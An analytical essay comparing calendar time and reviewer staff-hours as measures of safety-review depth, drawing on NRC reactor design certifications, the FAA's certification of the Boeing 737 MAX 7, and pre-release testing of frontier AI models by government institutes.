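# Calendar Time and Reviewer Effort as Measures of How Deep a Safety Review Goes

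## What a safety review does and how its size is counted

In a safety review, a regulator or another outside body examines whether a product is safe enough to build, sell or release. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews reactor designs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews aircraft. More recently, government institutes have begun to test frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, before release. The applicant is the company asking for approval, whether a reactor designer, an aircraft maker or an AI developer. Its safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe, and the review consists largely of checking whether that argument holds.

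Reactor and aircraft reviews commonly take years, while AI reviews take days or weeks. This difference does not by itself show that the AI reviews are shallow, because a review can last a long time without much happening in it. The AI reviews may still be shallow, but comparing them with the others requires knowing what the reviewers do.

### Certifying a reactor design

A design certification is the NRC's approval of a standard reactor design, separate from permission to build one at a particular site. It lasts 15 years, and a company that later applies to build the reactor does not have to reargue the design questions the certification settled. The regulation in the eCFR (the federal government's online edition of its rules) therefore requires the certification application to include enough design information for the Commission to "reach a final conclusion on all safety questions" before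 it certifies the design.

NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Application Reviews*, a staff report on the certifications finished or under way by 2016, describes the stages. Most companies talk to the staff before applying, though nothing obliges them to. When the application arrives, the staff spend about two months on an acceptance review, in which they decide whether it is complete and technically sufficient to work on. The safety review proper then has six phases:

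1. The staff write a preliminary safety evaluation report and prepare requests for additional information (RAIs), formal written questions that the applicant must answer.
2. They write a second version of the report that lists the unresolved matters as "open items".
3. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews that version. The committee has up to 15 members, according to the American Nuclear Society, drawn from industry, universities, national laboratories and government, and federal law gives it a role in licensing.
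4. The staff close the open items and write an advanced version of the report.
5. The committee reviews the advanced version.
6. The staff issue the final safety evaluation report.

Besides RAIs, the staff use audits and confirmatory analyses. In an audit, reviewers examine the applicant's underlying documents that are not part of the application. In a confirmatory analysis, the regulator runs its own calculation or test to check the applicant's result. The NRC did more confirmatory analysis for the AP600, a Westinghouse design whose safety systems rely on gravity and other natural forces instead of electric pumps, than for the two more conventional designs it had certified before. A round is one cycle of question or test, answer or fix, and recheck. If the staff find an answer inadequate, they ask again, which begins a second round.

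The last step is rulemaking, because the NRC certifies a design by writing it into federal regulations. It must publish a proposed rule, take public comments and publish a final rule. In 2016 the staff's goals for a large reactor of a familiar kind were 2 months for acceptance, 42 for the safety review and another 8 to finish the rule, a total of 52 months.

The six phases come from a 2007 planning template. The NRC scheduled each of its 1990s reviews individually, and it has varied the template's pattern since 2007. For the US460, a newer design from the company NuScale, NRC staff used four phases with a single committee review. In March 2026 the NRC opened an optional licensing route, Part 53, alongside the older ones (NRC, 2026). A wider rewrite of the licensing rules is also under way. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists a proposed rule from July 2026 and a final rule due in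 February 2027.

### Certifying an aircraft

The FAA approves the design of a new aircraft by issuing a type certificate. Its internal manual, *Type Certification* (2023), divides this work into five phases, from conceptual design to the paperwork after approval. Its public guide, *How it Works* (2026), lists seven because it also covers approval of the manufacturer's production system.

Early in the project, the FAA establishes the certification basis, which lists the regulations the aircraft must meet and the version of each, and the applicant agrees to it. If the existing rules do not adequately cover an unusual feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it. After the applicant agrees to the list, the FAA can add new policy only to deal with an unsafe feature that it has already ordered other projects to correct. The applicant then completes a certification plan showing how it will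 demonstrate compliance with each rule, by ground test, flight test, analysis or similarity to an earlier design.

The applicant then *shows* compliance by running the tests, doing the analysis and writing the reports. The FAA *finds* compliance by deciding, rule by rule, whether that evidence proves what the applicant claims. FAA inspectors also check that the article under test matches the drawings, because testing a different part would not show that the design complies.

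Flight testing is normally serial work, meaning that each step cannot start until the one before it has finished. The company's pilots fly the aircraft first and report the results. The FAA then reviews the report, chooses which results to repeat and authorises the official flights, though in some cases the company and the FAA fly the tests together. People or machines can divide parallel work among themselves, as when one engineer reads the fire-protection reports while another reads those on the landing gear.

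The FAA delegates most compliance findings, which means that the applicant's own employees make them on the regulator's behalf. It acknowledges in the manual that heavy workloads limit its staff's involvement to "a small fraction of the whole". The agency can appoint individuals or, under the programme in FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures*, authorise a whole organisation to act as its representative. FAA staff keep the findings most critical to safety, along with special conditions and other unusual matters. They accept some delegated findings without looking at them and review others at their discretion, and the FAA instructs them in the manual not to tell the applicant which ones they review. According to the FAA, certifying a new type by this process takes five to nine years, and certifying an amended type takes three to five. The Boeing 737 MAX, an amended type,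 took about five.

### Testing an AI model before release

Frontier AI has no equally settled procedure. One early account comes from the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a typical test, the developer gives outside evaluators access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that may differ from the one it later releases. The evaluation window is the time evaluators have to test the checkpoint before the model's release.

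AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four techniques. Automated evaluations put large sets of questions to the model, and another language model grades the answers against criteria that human experts wrote. Agent evaluations give the model software tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. The evaluators then report their findings, and the developer may strengthen its safeguards in response. AISI planned to begin with automated tests, which take a few days, and to move on to manual work lasting up to several weeks if the results looked worrying.

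An FAA engineer has a certification basis to check against, and AISI had no equivalent. This difference matters as much as the difference in time. AISI hoped eventually to define in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold, but it considered the science "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to certify a model as safe. Its tests could establish that a model had a particular capability, or that a safeguard failed under a particular attack, but others had to decide whether the model was safe enough to release.

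### Duration, effort and depth

People want to know how deep any of these reviews goes. Review depth is how much of the safety argument the reviewers checked, how independently they checked it, and whether their findings could change the product or the decision. A reviewer who reruns an accident calculation on the regulator's own software has gone deeper than one who reads the applicant's printout, and the review is deeper still if a bad result can delay the certificate.

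Depth has no unit, and no agency publishes a figure for it. Agencies do record dates, and the NRC, which bills applicants by the hour, also records hours, so calendar duration and reviewer effort serve as proxies for depth. Calendar duration is the time from the start of a review to its decision, including time when nobody is working on it. Reviewer effort is the number of staff-hours the regulator or outside evaluator spends on the review, excluding the applicant's own work.

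A simple identity connects them:

reviewer effort = average number of reviewers × hours worked by each

The effort in a safety review is N × h × T, where N is the average number of reviewers, h is the hours each reviewer spends on it per month, and T is its calendar duration in months.

Two reviews can both last 12 months and differ tenfold in effort. In a hypothetical example, the first has 5 reviewers who each spend 20 hours a month on it because they have other projects, for a total of 5 × 20 × 12 = 1,200 staff-hours. The second has 10 reviewers who each spend 100 hours a month on it, for a total of 12,000 staff-hours.

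It is realistic to suppose that reviewers spend only part of their time on a given review. NRC planners have assumed that a reviewer may work on something else while waiting for an applicant's answer, and the staff caution that their table of review durations "may not reflect the actual staff level of effort".

Eighty people working 150 hours each could also reach 12,000 staff-hours in a single month. Staff-hours are by definition the number of people multiplied by the hours each works, so an equal total gives no reason to think that 80 people would learn in a month what 10 people learned in a year.

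### What the counts leave out

Calendar duration includes waiting as well as work. If an applicant asks for a one-year pause in a 42-month review, the total becomes 54 months even if the reviewers check nothing more. For this reason, NRC staff proposed in 2016 to publish both numbers.

The measured length of a review also depends on the start and end dates chosen. By the dates in NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design*, the final safety report for NuScale's first design came 41 months after NRC accepted the application and nearly 44 months after NRC received it. Counting to the certification rule, NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), gives six years. All three figures leave out work done before the application, including eight years of preliminary talks between NuScale and NRC staff.

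Staff-hours exclude idle time but are still an imperfect measure. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) has the best public figures, which range from 108,000 to 257,104 hours across six design certifications. These hours include project management as well as engineering review. They exclude talks before the application and work by outside contractors, whom the NRC uses for extra staff or particular expertise and whose cost it could not supply for design certifications. The agency also charges the same hourly rate whoever does the work, so neither the hours nor the bill shows whether a specialist or a newcomer reviewed a difficult chapter.

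The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's trade body, regards the cost of a review as the "most meaningful indicator" of how much information the NRC demands, since cost reflects total staff time. But the costs in its *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) include talks held before the application, while the durations leave out the time those talks took. Dividing cost by duration therefore overstates spending per year of review.

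Reviewer effort excludes the applicant's hours by definition. This is a larger omission, and how much it matters depends on the industry. Under delegation, some company employees do work the regulator would otherwise do, so a low count of FAA hours could mean that few people checked the aircraft or that many did and the company paid them. Whether a check by the applicant's own employee is worth as much as one by an outsider depends on the employee's independence, which therefore affects the depth of the review.

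Staff-hours also leave out equipment. A confirmatory experiment may need a costly test rig but only a few people to run it. The problem is worse with computing in AI reviews, where a handful of evaluators can start an automated run that puts thousands of questions to a model overnight. Their hours will understate how much they tested, but counting the questions may overstate it, since AISI itself warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone.

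These gaps allow three positions on how to judge a review. Some people go by length, arguing that problems take time to surface and fixes take time to test, so a short review cannot have gone deep however many people worked on it. Others consider staff-hours the better guide because they measure the work of checking, and no checking happens in an idle month. A third group argues that both numbers can be large in a poor review, so one should ask directly what the reviewers knew, what they tested for themselves and what they had the power to change.

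For reactors and aircraft, the disagreement is mostly about how to read existing records, but for frontier AI it affects what a review could achieve. If depth depends on hours of reviewer effort, the few weeks a developer spends on a review might be enough, given sufficient skilled people and computing. If depth comes from rounds of questions, fixes and retests, each waiting on the one before, a review may need a minimum time that extra staff and machines cannot shorten.

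## The case for judging a review by its length

Outsiders can check a review's calendar duration more easily than anything else about it. The NRC publishes its letter accepting a reactor application, and the rule certifying the design appears on a known date in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. Staff-hours, by contrast, come from the agency's own timesheets. An agency that wanted to look thorough could record more hours by assigning more people, but it could not claim a longer review than the public dates allow. Months are also easier to compare across the NRC, the FAA and a government AI institute than hours of review, which may be worked by specialists or beginners.

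Convenience alone doesn't make length a good measure of a review's depth. People who judge reviews by length therefore argue mainly that a longer review allows time for evidence to emerge that no number of reviewers could have produced earlier, and for people outside the agency to object before it decides.

### Evidence that arrives late

The ESBWR, a boiling-water reactor from GE Hitachi, is the clearest case. The company applied for certification in August 2005. In late 2011, NRC staff said they needed more information about the steam dryer, which removes water droplets from steam before it reaches the turbine. The concern arose from operating plants that had raised their output above the original level, according to a 2016 report by NRC staff. The Commission did not approve the certification until September 2014, nine years after the application.

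If the review had kept to schedule, it would have ended before the staff asked about the dryer. In 2001 they had predicted that a certification would take 42 to 60 months from application to final rule. Even at 60 months, the NRC would have certified the ESBWR in August 2010, more than a year before the question came up. The staff had finished the main safety review by about March 2011, so they asked the question during rulemaking, which took 43 months instead of the planned year or so.

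However, the review was still open in late 2011 largely by accident, not because anyone had delayed it to wait for news from operating plants. The staff attribute the earlier delays to a change of reviewers when the NRC set up a new office, to revised rules and guidance, and to a large number of requests for additional information that both sides struggled to process. The NRC also does not say when the trouble at the operating plants began, so a better-staffed team might have raised the matter sooner.

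Construction abroad is firmer evidence, because its lessons become available only once building starts. The NRC certified Westinghouse's AP1000 in January 2006, and the company applied to amend the design the next year. While the staff reviewed the amendment, builders at two sites in China were constructing AP1000s and finding changes the design needed. Westinghouse submitted those changes to the NRC, which lengthened the review, and the amended rule came out in December 2011.

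The EPR, a reactor from the French company AREVA, was under construction in Finland and France when the NRC accepted the application in February 2008, and work on two more began in China in 2009 and 2010. Regulators from these countries and the United States shared information about the design. Their main shared concerns included its digital control systems, and in July 2013 NRC staff told AREVA that it had not shown that those systems were independent and diverse enough. But construction abroad also added to the staff's work, because AREVA sometimes changed the American design to match the overseas plants after the staff had finished reviewing the relevant section, and they had to review it again.

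A regulator has more power before it decides than afterwards, even though it can still deal with late evidence after approval, as the AP1000 amendment shows. For example, Boeing discovered after the 737 MAX entered service that the plane's engine anti-ice system could overheat, according to The Chronicle's *Under pressure, Boeing drops request for 737 MAX 7 safety exemption*. The system blows hot air onto the engine inlet, and if pilots left it on in dry air, the heat could damage the inlet's carbon-composite structure and break it apart. The FAA warned in August 2023 that the debris could penetrate the cabin or make the aircraft uncontrollable.

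The MAX 8 and MAX 9 already had their certificates, so the FAA let them keep flying but ordered pilots to run the system for no more than five minutes in dry air. The same flaw held up approval of the smaller MAX 7, which had no certificate and had to meet every rule. Boeing needed either a new design or an exemption.

### Time for other people to object

Boeing first asked for an exemption until 31 May 2026 while it developed a fix, and the public had 20 days to comment (FAA, *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company*, 2023). By the end of 2023, observers expected the FAA to grant it as early as January 2024.

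On 5 January 2024 a piece of fuselage blew out of a MAX 9 in flight, and scrutiny of Boeing increased. The Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines pilots, opposed the exemption because it relied on pilots remembering to switch the system off. Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, also urged the FAA to refuse it, noting in a letter of 24 January that Boeing did not expect a permanent fix until 2026 (Duckworth, 2024). Boeing withdrew the petition the following Monday and promised to fix the system before certification.

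The senator's letter came a month after the comment period had closed. An FAA decision in the first days of January would have come before both the letter and the accident that drew attention to the petition. The pilots and the senator did not test anything, but their objections changed the aircraft that the FAA eventually approved. Reactor certification deliberately makes room for outsiders: the advisory committee and members of the public who comment on the proposed rule. They need time to read what the staff have spent years writing.

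### Who relies on length

The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 after what it called "almost a decade of extensive review". It also listed areas in which it had done or directly reviewed significant work, including flight controls, system safety assessments and human factors. But it put the decade first and gave no other figure in its account of the review.

In AI, people use length to set expectations for future reviews. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) tells developers how they can comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter says that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" (quoted in miclchen, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*). AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations of AI, is weaker. It calls 20 business days "often necessary", and only for "substantially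 novel systems".

Neither passage sets a legal minimum. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code a "voluntary tool", and no law requires developers to follow AEF-1. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the AI Act by other appropriate methods. A developer could therefore allow less time and still argue that it had met the Act. The code still has some practical weight because the Act is binding. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

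An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty calendar days are about as long as 20 business days, but the figure is a maximum, so two days' access would also fit. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the legal publication Lawfare argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the government's arrangements amount to licensing in practice.

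These AI periods measure something different from the FAA's decade, which covered the whole time up to a decision. Twenty business days is how long evaluators should have to do their work, and it doesn't determine how much of the safety case they will manage to check.

### How much of the MAX 7's decade was review

The MAX 7 is a good test of the argument from length because its approval took far longer than the usual three to five years, and the FAA itself drew attention to how long it took. The aircraft is an amended type, meaning a variant of one the FAA had already certified.

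Even the starting point of the decade is uncertain. The FAA did not give one. In a report by the Associated Press, ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026), the count of nearly ten years begins when Boeing unveiled the aircraft, which is a marketing date. Boeing (2026) dates the test programme from 2018. The aircraft first flew in March of that year and completed the FAA's formal flight tests in late 2021, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing 737 Derivatives Move Into Final Certification Phases* (2026). From first flight to approval is about 100 months, which divide roughly as follows:

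| Period | Length | What took up the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 to late 2021 | 45 months | Test flights; two MAX 8 crashes and the worldwide grounding; new FAA requirements |
| Late 2021 to January 2024 | 25 months | Boeing's safety assessments and the FAA's review of them; the anti-ice flaw and the exemption request |
| January 2024 to August 2026 | 30 months | Boeing's anti-ice redesign; remaining submissions and FAA approvals |

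The first period includes a long interruption unrelated to any special difficulty in the MAX 7. Aero Corner's *Boeing Has Finished Certification Flight Testing on the 737 MAX 7* (2026) recounts that Boeing had expected certification in 2019. Then two MAX 8s crashed, killing 346 people, and the FAA overhauled its certification of Boeing aircraft. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, and the FAA later required changes to the MAX 7 in response. Boeing also blames the pandemic and the move to new certification processes for the delay. Some of these months were spent working out the rules, before anyone could check the aircraft against them.

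In the second period, both Boeing and the FAA were working. A system safety assessment is a document in which Boeing analyses how a system could fail and shows that the aircraft would survive the failure. Deccan Herald's *FAA says Boeing has not completed work needed for 737 MAX 7*, a Reuters report, describes an FAA letter from September 2022. By then the agency had accepted just under 10% of the assessments, and another 70% were "in various stages of review and revision". The 70% figure combines the FAA's reviewing with Boeing's revising. AIN's *Boeing Preaches Safety Ethic as Work on Max 7, Max 10 Persists* (2022) reports that Boeing had not yet submitted six others, which the FAA official who wrote the letter called "most concerning".

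These documents can be very long. Boeing's *The 737 MAX certification testing you don’t see* (2026) reports 31 assessments and tens of thousands of hours of analysis for the larger 737-10, and one manager recalls an assessment of 15,000 pages. Boeing spent those hours, so they do not count as reviewer effort. But FAA staff need a good deal of time to accept such a document responsibly, and that must account for some of the length of the MAX 7's review.

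The third period depended mostly on Boeing. Its preferred anti-ice fix created another safety problem, and its engineers had to start again, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. In January 2026 the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, denied to reporters that his agency was holding up approval. *US official says FAA not the roadblock to Boeing MAX 7, 10* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Boeing still has to do their work." Bedford had an obvious interest in saying so, but Aviation Week also reports that the redesign determined the timing. In mid-July Boeing still had 5% of its certification paperwork to finish, according to its *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026). The FAA approved the aircraft less than three weeks later.

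The redesign therefore accounts for about 30 of the 100 months, although other work continued alongside it. The FAA's share of the rest is unknown, because the agency gave neither staff-hours nor a breakdown of the time. Testing on the aircraft took little of the time. Boeing counts 1,035 hours, 686 in the air and 349 on the ground, or about ten hours a month since the first flight.

Someone who trusts length might count redesign time as part of the review, because a review's depth includes whether its findings can change the product. The MAX 7 left the process with new flight-control software, better cockpit alerts and a different anti-ice system. These changes are themselves the evidence of the review's depth, and they would be just as impressive if Boeing had made them in two years. Boeing discovered the anti-ice flaw itself, and the FAA contributed by judging how serious it was and withholding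 the certificate until Boeing had fixed it.

A review can also take longer because little work is being done on it. The NRC accepted Mitsubishi's application for its US-APWR reactor in February 2008 without having budgeted for the project, so the review started slowly. In late 2013 Mitsubishi asked to slow the review because it needed its engineers to help restart Japanese reactors after the Fukushima accident, and NRC staff cut their work to a chapter or two at a time. By 2016 the review had been open for eight years. The original AP1000 review took 46 months from application to certificate, so ranking the two by length would put the unfinished US-APWR review well ahead.

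### What a short window rules out

Defenders of length can accept all of this and still make a narrower claim. A long review may contain very little checking, but no review can contain a test that takes longer than the review itself. On this view, duration sets an upper limit on depth, and a reader should use it to rule things out. If a review took four weeks, the reader can conclude that nobody ran a six-week experiment or learned anything from a year of use during it. The reader can infer almost nothing from ten years about how carefully the FAA read Boeing's safety assessments.

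The claim fits the 20-business-day guidance well, since the drafters treat time as necessary for good evaluation. It also fits AISI's plan to follow quick automated tests with slower manual ones. An evaluator with only one week could finish the automated tests but would have to drop or shorten the manual ones.

Limited time has already prevented an outside evaluator from reaching a formal conclusion about a frontier model. Anthropic gave Apollo Research access to Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026. According to the passage from Anthropic's report that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment at that stage.

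Even so, time is not always the only limit. Apollo had difficulty developing experiments, and a larger team might have developed them faster, but more people could not have given the NRC a Chinese building site to learn from in 2008. A short window necessarily rules out only evidence that depends on events outside the review or on steps that nobody can speed up.

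## The case for judging a review by staff-hours

The main argument for judging a review by reviewer effort instead of calendar time is that reviewers find problems only while they are working. An engineer has to read a chapter, notice that an assumption looks weak, write a question and study the answer, and every step takes hours of attention.

Calendar time also includes waiting, as NRC staff cautioned about their own table of durations. The clearest case is the review of Mitsubishi's US-APWR, which the NRC slowed at the company's request, lowering the project's priority and setting no dates for the later phases. The Nuclear Energy Institute counted the review as 7.3 years old in April 2015 and 9.9 years old in November 2017, but NRC staff presumably did far less checking in those last 2.6 years than in the first 2.6.

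The staff plan to publish the NRC's own review time separately from the total, and that figure would exclude such pauses. They also said they would consider formally suspending a review if the applicant could not support it, and that delays caused by the NRC would become easier to see. These changes would make the durations fairer to both sides, but the durations would still not show how many people had worked on a review.

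### What nine reactor reviews cost

Because the NRC bills by the hour, fees give a rough idea of effort even where the agency has not published the hours. In the table below, most of the figures for calendar time, fees, questions and audits come from the Nuclear Energy Institute, and the lengths of the safety reviews come from NRC staff. For NuScale, the calendar time runs from the application to the NRC's final rule, the length of the safety review is based on the dates in the NRC's schedule, and the fee comes from Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts* (2021).

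| Design | Calendar years | Safety review (months) | Fees (millions of 2017 dollars) | Questions (RAIs) | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | 9.6 | 61 | 32.1 | 2,317 | 5 |
| System 80+ | 8.2 | 39 | 24.1 | 532 | 10 |
| AP600 | 7.5 | 69 | 41.0 | 5,005 | 15 |
| AP1000, with amendment | 8.4 | 27 + 43 | 55.4 | 7,022 | 34 |
| ESBWR | 9.1 | 63 | 78.4 | 7,345 | 33 |
| US EPR | 7.2 (suspended) | unfinished | 90.6 | 8,055 | 50 |
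| US-APWR | 7.3 (April 2015) | unfinished | 94.8 | 9,044* | 41* |
| APR1400 | 2.9* | 42 (planned) | no total | 2,378* | 29* |
| NuScale | 6.1 | 41 | about 70 (not adjusted) | 1,111* | 22* |

*As of November 2017, with the review still open.

The AP1000's 8.4 years are the sum of 3.8 years for the original certification and 4.6 for the amendment. Including the 16 months between the two would bring the total to 9.8 years. The ABWR's 9.6 years include 36 months before the safety review began, because General Electric sent in its application in pieces between 1987 and 1989.

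The first seven reviews lasted between 7.2 and 9.6 years, so the longest took only a third more time than the shortest. Their fees varied far more, from $24.1 million for the System 80+ to $94.8 million for the unfinished US-APWR, and the number of questions ranged from 532 to more than 9,000.

A rank correlation measures how well one ordering predicts another. It is +1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is

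ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of reviews and d is the difference between a review's rank by duration and its rank by cost. The ABWR, for example, was the longest of the seven and the second cheapest, so its d is 5. The other differences are 3 for the System 80+, 0 for the AP600, 1 each for the AP1000 and the ESBWR, and 5 each for the EPR and the US-APWR. Their squares add up to 86, which gives ρ = 1 − 516/336, or about −0.54.

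Taken at face value, the coefficient of −0.54 means that longer reviews tended to cost less, but seven cases are too few to establish this. If duration and cost were unrelated, chance would produce a coefficient at least this far from zero more than one time in five. The result also depends mostly on the two unfinished reviews, which were both very expensive and had their durations cut off early in the count. The coefficient for the other five is +0.2. Just measuring the US-APWR review up to November 2017, which makes it 9.9 years long instead of 7.3, changes the coefficient from −0.54 to about +0.18.

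The seven reviews do at least show that nobody could have worked out the effort from the length. The NRC spent 8.2 years reviewing the System 80+ and 7.2 reviewing the EPR, but charged nearly four times as much for the EPR.

### Where length does better

Calendar duration tracks cost more closely if one counts only the safety review and leaves out acceptance and rulemaking. For the five finished designs among the seven, with the AP1000's two safety reviews added together, the rank correlation between months of safety review and cost is +0.7. That is only five cases, and adding NuScale, which had a short review and high fees, lowers the correlation to about +0.4. But it suggests that part of the problem with calendar duration is the choice of start and end dates.

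A larger sample shows the same pattern. NRC's *Responses to Requests for Information*, a 2015 set of answers to two US senators, gives the length and cost of 47 reviews of licence renewals, which let an existing plant run beyond its original term. The NRC reviewed some of these jointly, so there are 45 entries, and the rank correlation between months and dollars across them is about +0.6. Renewals resemble one another much more than new reactor designs do, and when the job is nearly the same each time, longer reviews do tend to be bigger.

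Some of that +0.6 is probably spurious. The dollars are not adjusted for inflation, and later renewals generally took longer, so a late review would look both long and expensive even if it took the staff no more work. Individual cases also vary widely. The thirteen renewals that took exactly 22 months cost between $1.8 million and $3.5 million. Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, took 76 months but cost about half as much as Callaway, in Missouri, which took 39.

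The same answers include an even wider gap, between two reviews that cost almost the same although one lasted seven times as long. Both were for power uprates, which are permissions to run a reactor above its existing output limit. The NRC charged $2.17 million for the Browns Ferry 1 review, which ended when the owner withdrew its application after 113 months. It charged $2.14 million for the St. Lucie 1 review and approved that uprate in 16 months.

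Counting questions instead of dollars does not help much, because the count depends on who makes it. The Nuclear Energy Institute found 8,055 questions for the EPR and 7,345 for the ESBWR. The NRC gave the senators lower counts, 629 for the EPR and 5,037 for the ESBWR, because an item in its tracking system can hold several questions on one topic. The EPR drew more questions than the ESBWR by the institute's count, but only about an eighth as many by the NRC's.

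### From fees to hours

Fees are still only an indirect measure of effort. Gilbert, Greenwald and Ibarra (2021), in *Unlocking Advanced Nuclear Innovation*, explain that the hourly rate covers support staff, the NRC's general administration and its inspector general as well as the reviewer. The rate excludes contractors who work directly on reviews, whom the agency bills for separately. Dividing an applicant's total fees by the hourly rate can therefore overstate the hours that NRC staff worked.

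The rate also changes over time for reasons unrelated to reviewing. According to the NRC, the support costs in its fee calculations rose from $126.7 million in 2000 to $486.0 million in 2014, though part of the rise came from changes in what it counted. Higher agency overhead can raise an applicant's bill without making the review of its reactor more thorough.

This may explain some of the growth in the table. The NRC recorded an average of 179,395 hours for six completed design certifications, with the highest figure 2.4 times the lowest. Fees for the five finished designs among the first seven differ by a factor of 3.3 after adjustment for inflation. The wider spread in fees is what one would expect if each hour had become more expensive, but the NRC does not name the six designs, so the two sets may not match.

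Fees will become a worse guide. Under the 2024 ADVANCE Act, developers of advanced reactors have qualified for a reduced hourly rate since October 2025. Two reviews that take the same number of hours can now have quite different bills, depending on when they took place and the type of reactor.

There is no comparable record for aircraft. As Gilbert and colleagues point out in the same study, the FAA does not charge for certifying a design, so outsiders have no bill from which to estimate its hours. The argument for staff-hours therefore relies heavily on reactors.

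### NuScale's quarter of a million hours

NuScale's small reactor is the design that can best be checked against public figures. The NRC planned a 42-month review and met the schedule. When the staff issued their final safety report in August 2020, NuScale Power announced that the process had included 115,000 hours reviewing its application. One could conclude from these figures that the review took 115,000 hours over 42 months.

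The company's wording does not support that. It attaches the hours to "the rigorous Phase 1 review process", the first of six phases. The fees can settle whether it meant this literally. By the end of February 2018, after 14 months, NuScale put its fees for the review at over $28 million, not counting the earlier talks with the staff. The NRC was using a rate of $265 an hour in its estimates at the time, and

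$28,000,000 ÷ $265 per hour ≈ 106,000 hours.

The 115,000 hours make sense only as the effort for the first phase, because the staff had worked nearly all of them within the first 14 months. If 115,000 had been the total, only about 9,000 hours would have remained for the next 30 months, and two or three people would have had to finish the safety report for a new kind of reactor.

Reuters Events gives the full total as more than a quarter of a million staff-hours and about $70 million in fees. It is a trade publication, but two checks support its figures. The fees work out to about $280 an hour, which is between the 2017 rate of $265 and the "almost $300" that the same article reports for 2021. The staff-hour total also agrees with the highest of the NRC's six figures, 257,104 hours, which is very likely NuScale's. On that total, Phase 1 would account for a little under half of the work.

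Converting review hours into a number of staff requires knowing how many hours a staff member spends reviewing in a year. The NRC calculates this from timesheets, multiplying the 2,080 paid hours in a working year by the share that technical staff spend directly on the agency's safety work rather than on leave, holidays and administration. The result for 2015 was 1,420 hours, or about 118 a month.

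At that rate, 250,000 hours are about 176 years of one person's work. Spread over 42 months, they come to 50 people working on nothing else:

50 people × 118 hours a month × 42 months ≈ 248,000 hours.

Staffing was above the average at first, with the equivalent of about 64 full-time people for the first 14 months, and then fell to about 40 for the next 30. The number of people involved was certainly larger, because the NRC divided the application among many branches whose engineers also had other work.

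Staff-hour figures also put an upper limit on how much the staff could have read. NuScale's application ran to more than 12,000 pages, and the company made another 2 million pages of supporting documents available for audits. If the staff had spent all 250,000 hours reading, they would have had about seven and a half minutes for each page. They also had to write questions, run calculations, hold meetings and draft a safety report, so they must have left most of the supporting pages unread or only glanced at them. Audits are meant to work this way, since reviewers look at a sample. But no one could work out from the review's 42-month length alone what share of the 2 million pages the NRC could have examined.

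NuScale says it spent over 2 million labour hours preparing the application, about eight for every hour the NRC spent checking it.

### Whether more hours meant more safety

The most determined critics of how many hours the NRC spends on reviews still accept that hours are the right measure. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which judges reviews mainly by their cost, argues that the extra hours added little safety. It reasons that newer designs are safer than older ones, so reviewing them should take less work. Instead, the cost of a certification rose about fourfold, more than new regulations could explain.

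The institute's leading example is NuScale, a design with a third as many safety systems as a large reactor. The NRC had originally forecast fees of $40 million. The institute also points to early site permits, which approve a location before anyone applies to build there. The cost of reviewing these permits more than tripled over about nine years, although the process had hardly changed. This is better evidence than the comparison between reactors because a change in the process can't explain much of the increase, though some sites are harder to assess than others.

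The institute describes wasted hours that would all count as reviewer effort. Staff and contractors arrived at audit meetings late, or without having agreed on what to ask. Some audits went beyond their stated scope. In other cases, reviewers agreed by phone that the information they wanted was already in the application, then sent the applicant a formal question about it anyway.

NuScale made a similar complaint after its review. Bergman (2021), the company's head of regulatory affairs, wrote to the NRC that its staff had demanded design details and test data that would be covered by later steps, such as quality assurance during manufacture and inspections during construction, and that this added cost and time "without improving the safety of the constructed facility". NRC staff replied that the law requires them to reach a safety finding on the design itself, and that they had relied on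 later programmes in several areas.

The two complaints are not independent, because the institute thanks Bergman in its report as a significant contributor. Six months before the letter, NuScale had cited the 115,000 hours in its announcement and thanked the NRC for a comprehensive review. A company has reason to advertise a regulator's hours when it is selling the reactor and to object to them when it is about to submit another application, as NuScale was at the time of the letter. Neither the announcement nor the letter is much evidence of what the hours achieved.

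An admission by the NRC carries more weight because it was against the agency's interest. *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) accepts part of the criticism of the NuScale certification. The agency had given NuScale a schedule but no estimate of the hours. It had made estimates internally but didn't notice early enough that it had exceeded them. The staff also concede that it was "not evident" that they could clearly tie resource allocation to the risk or safety significance of each part of the design.

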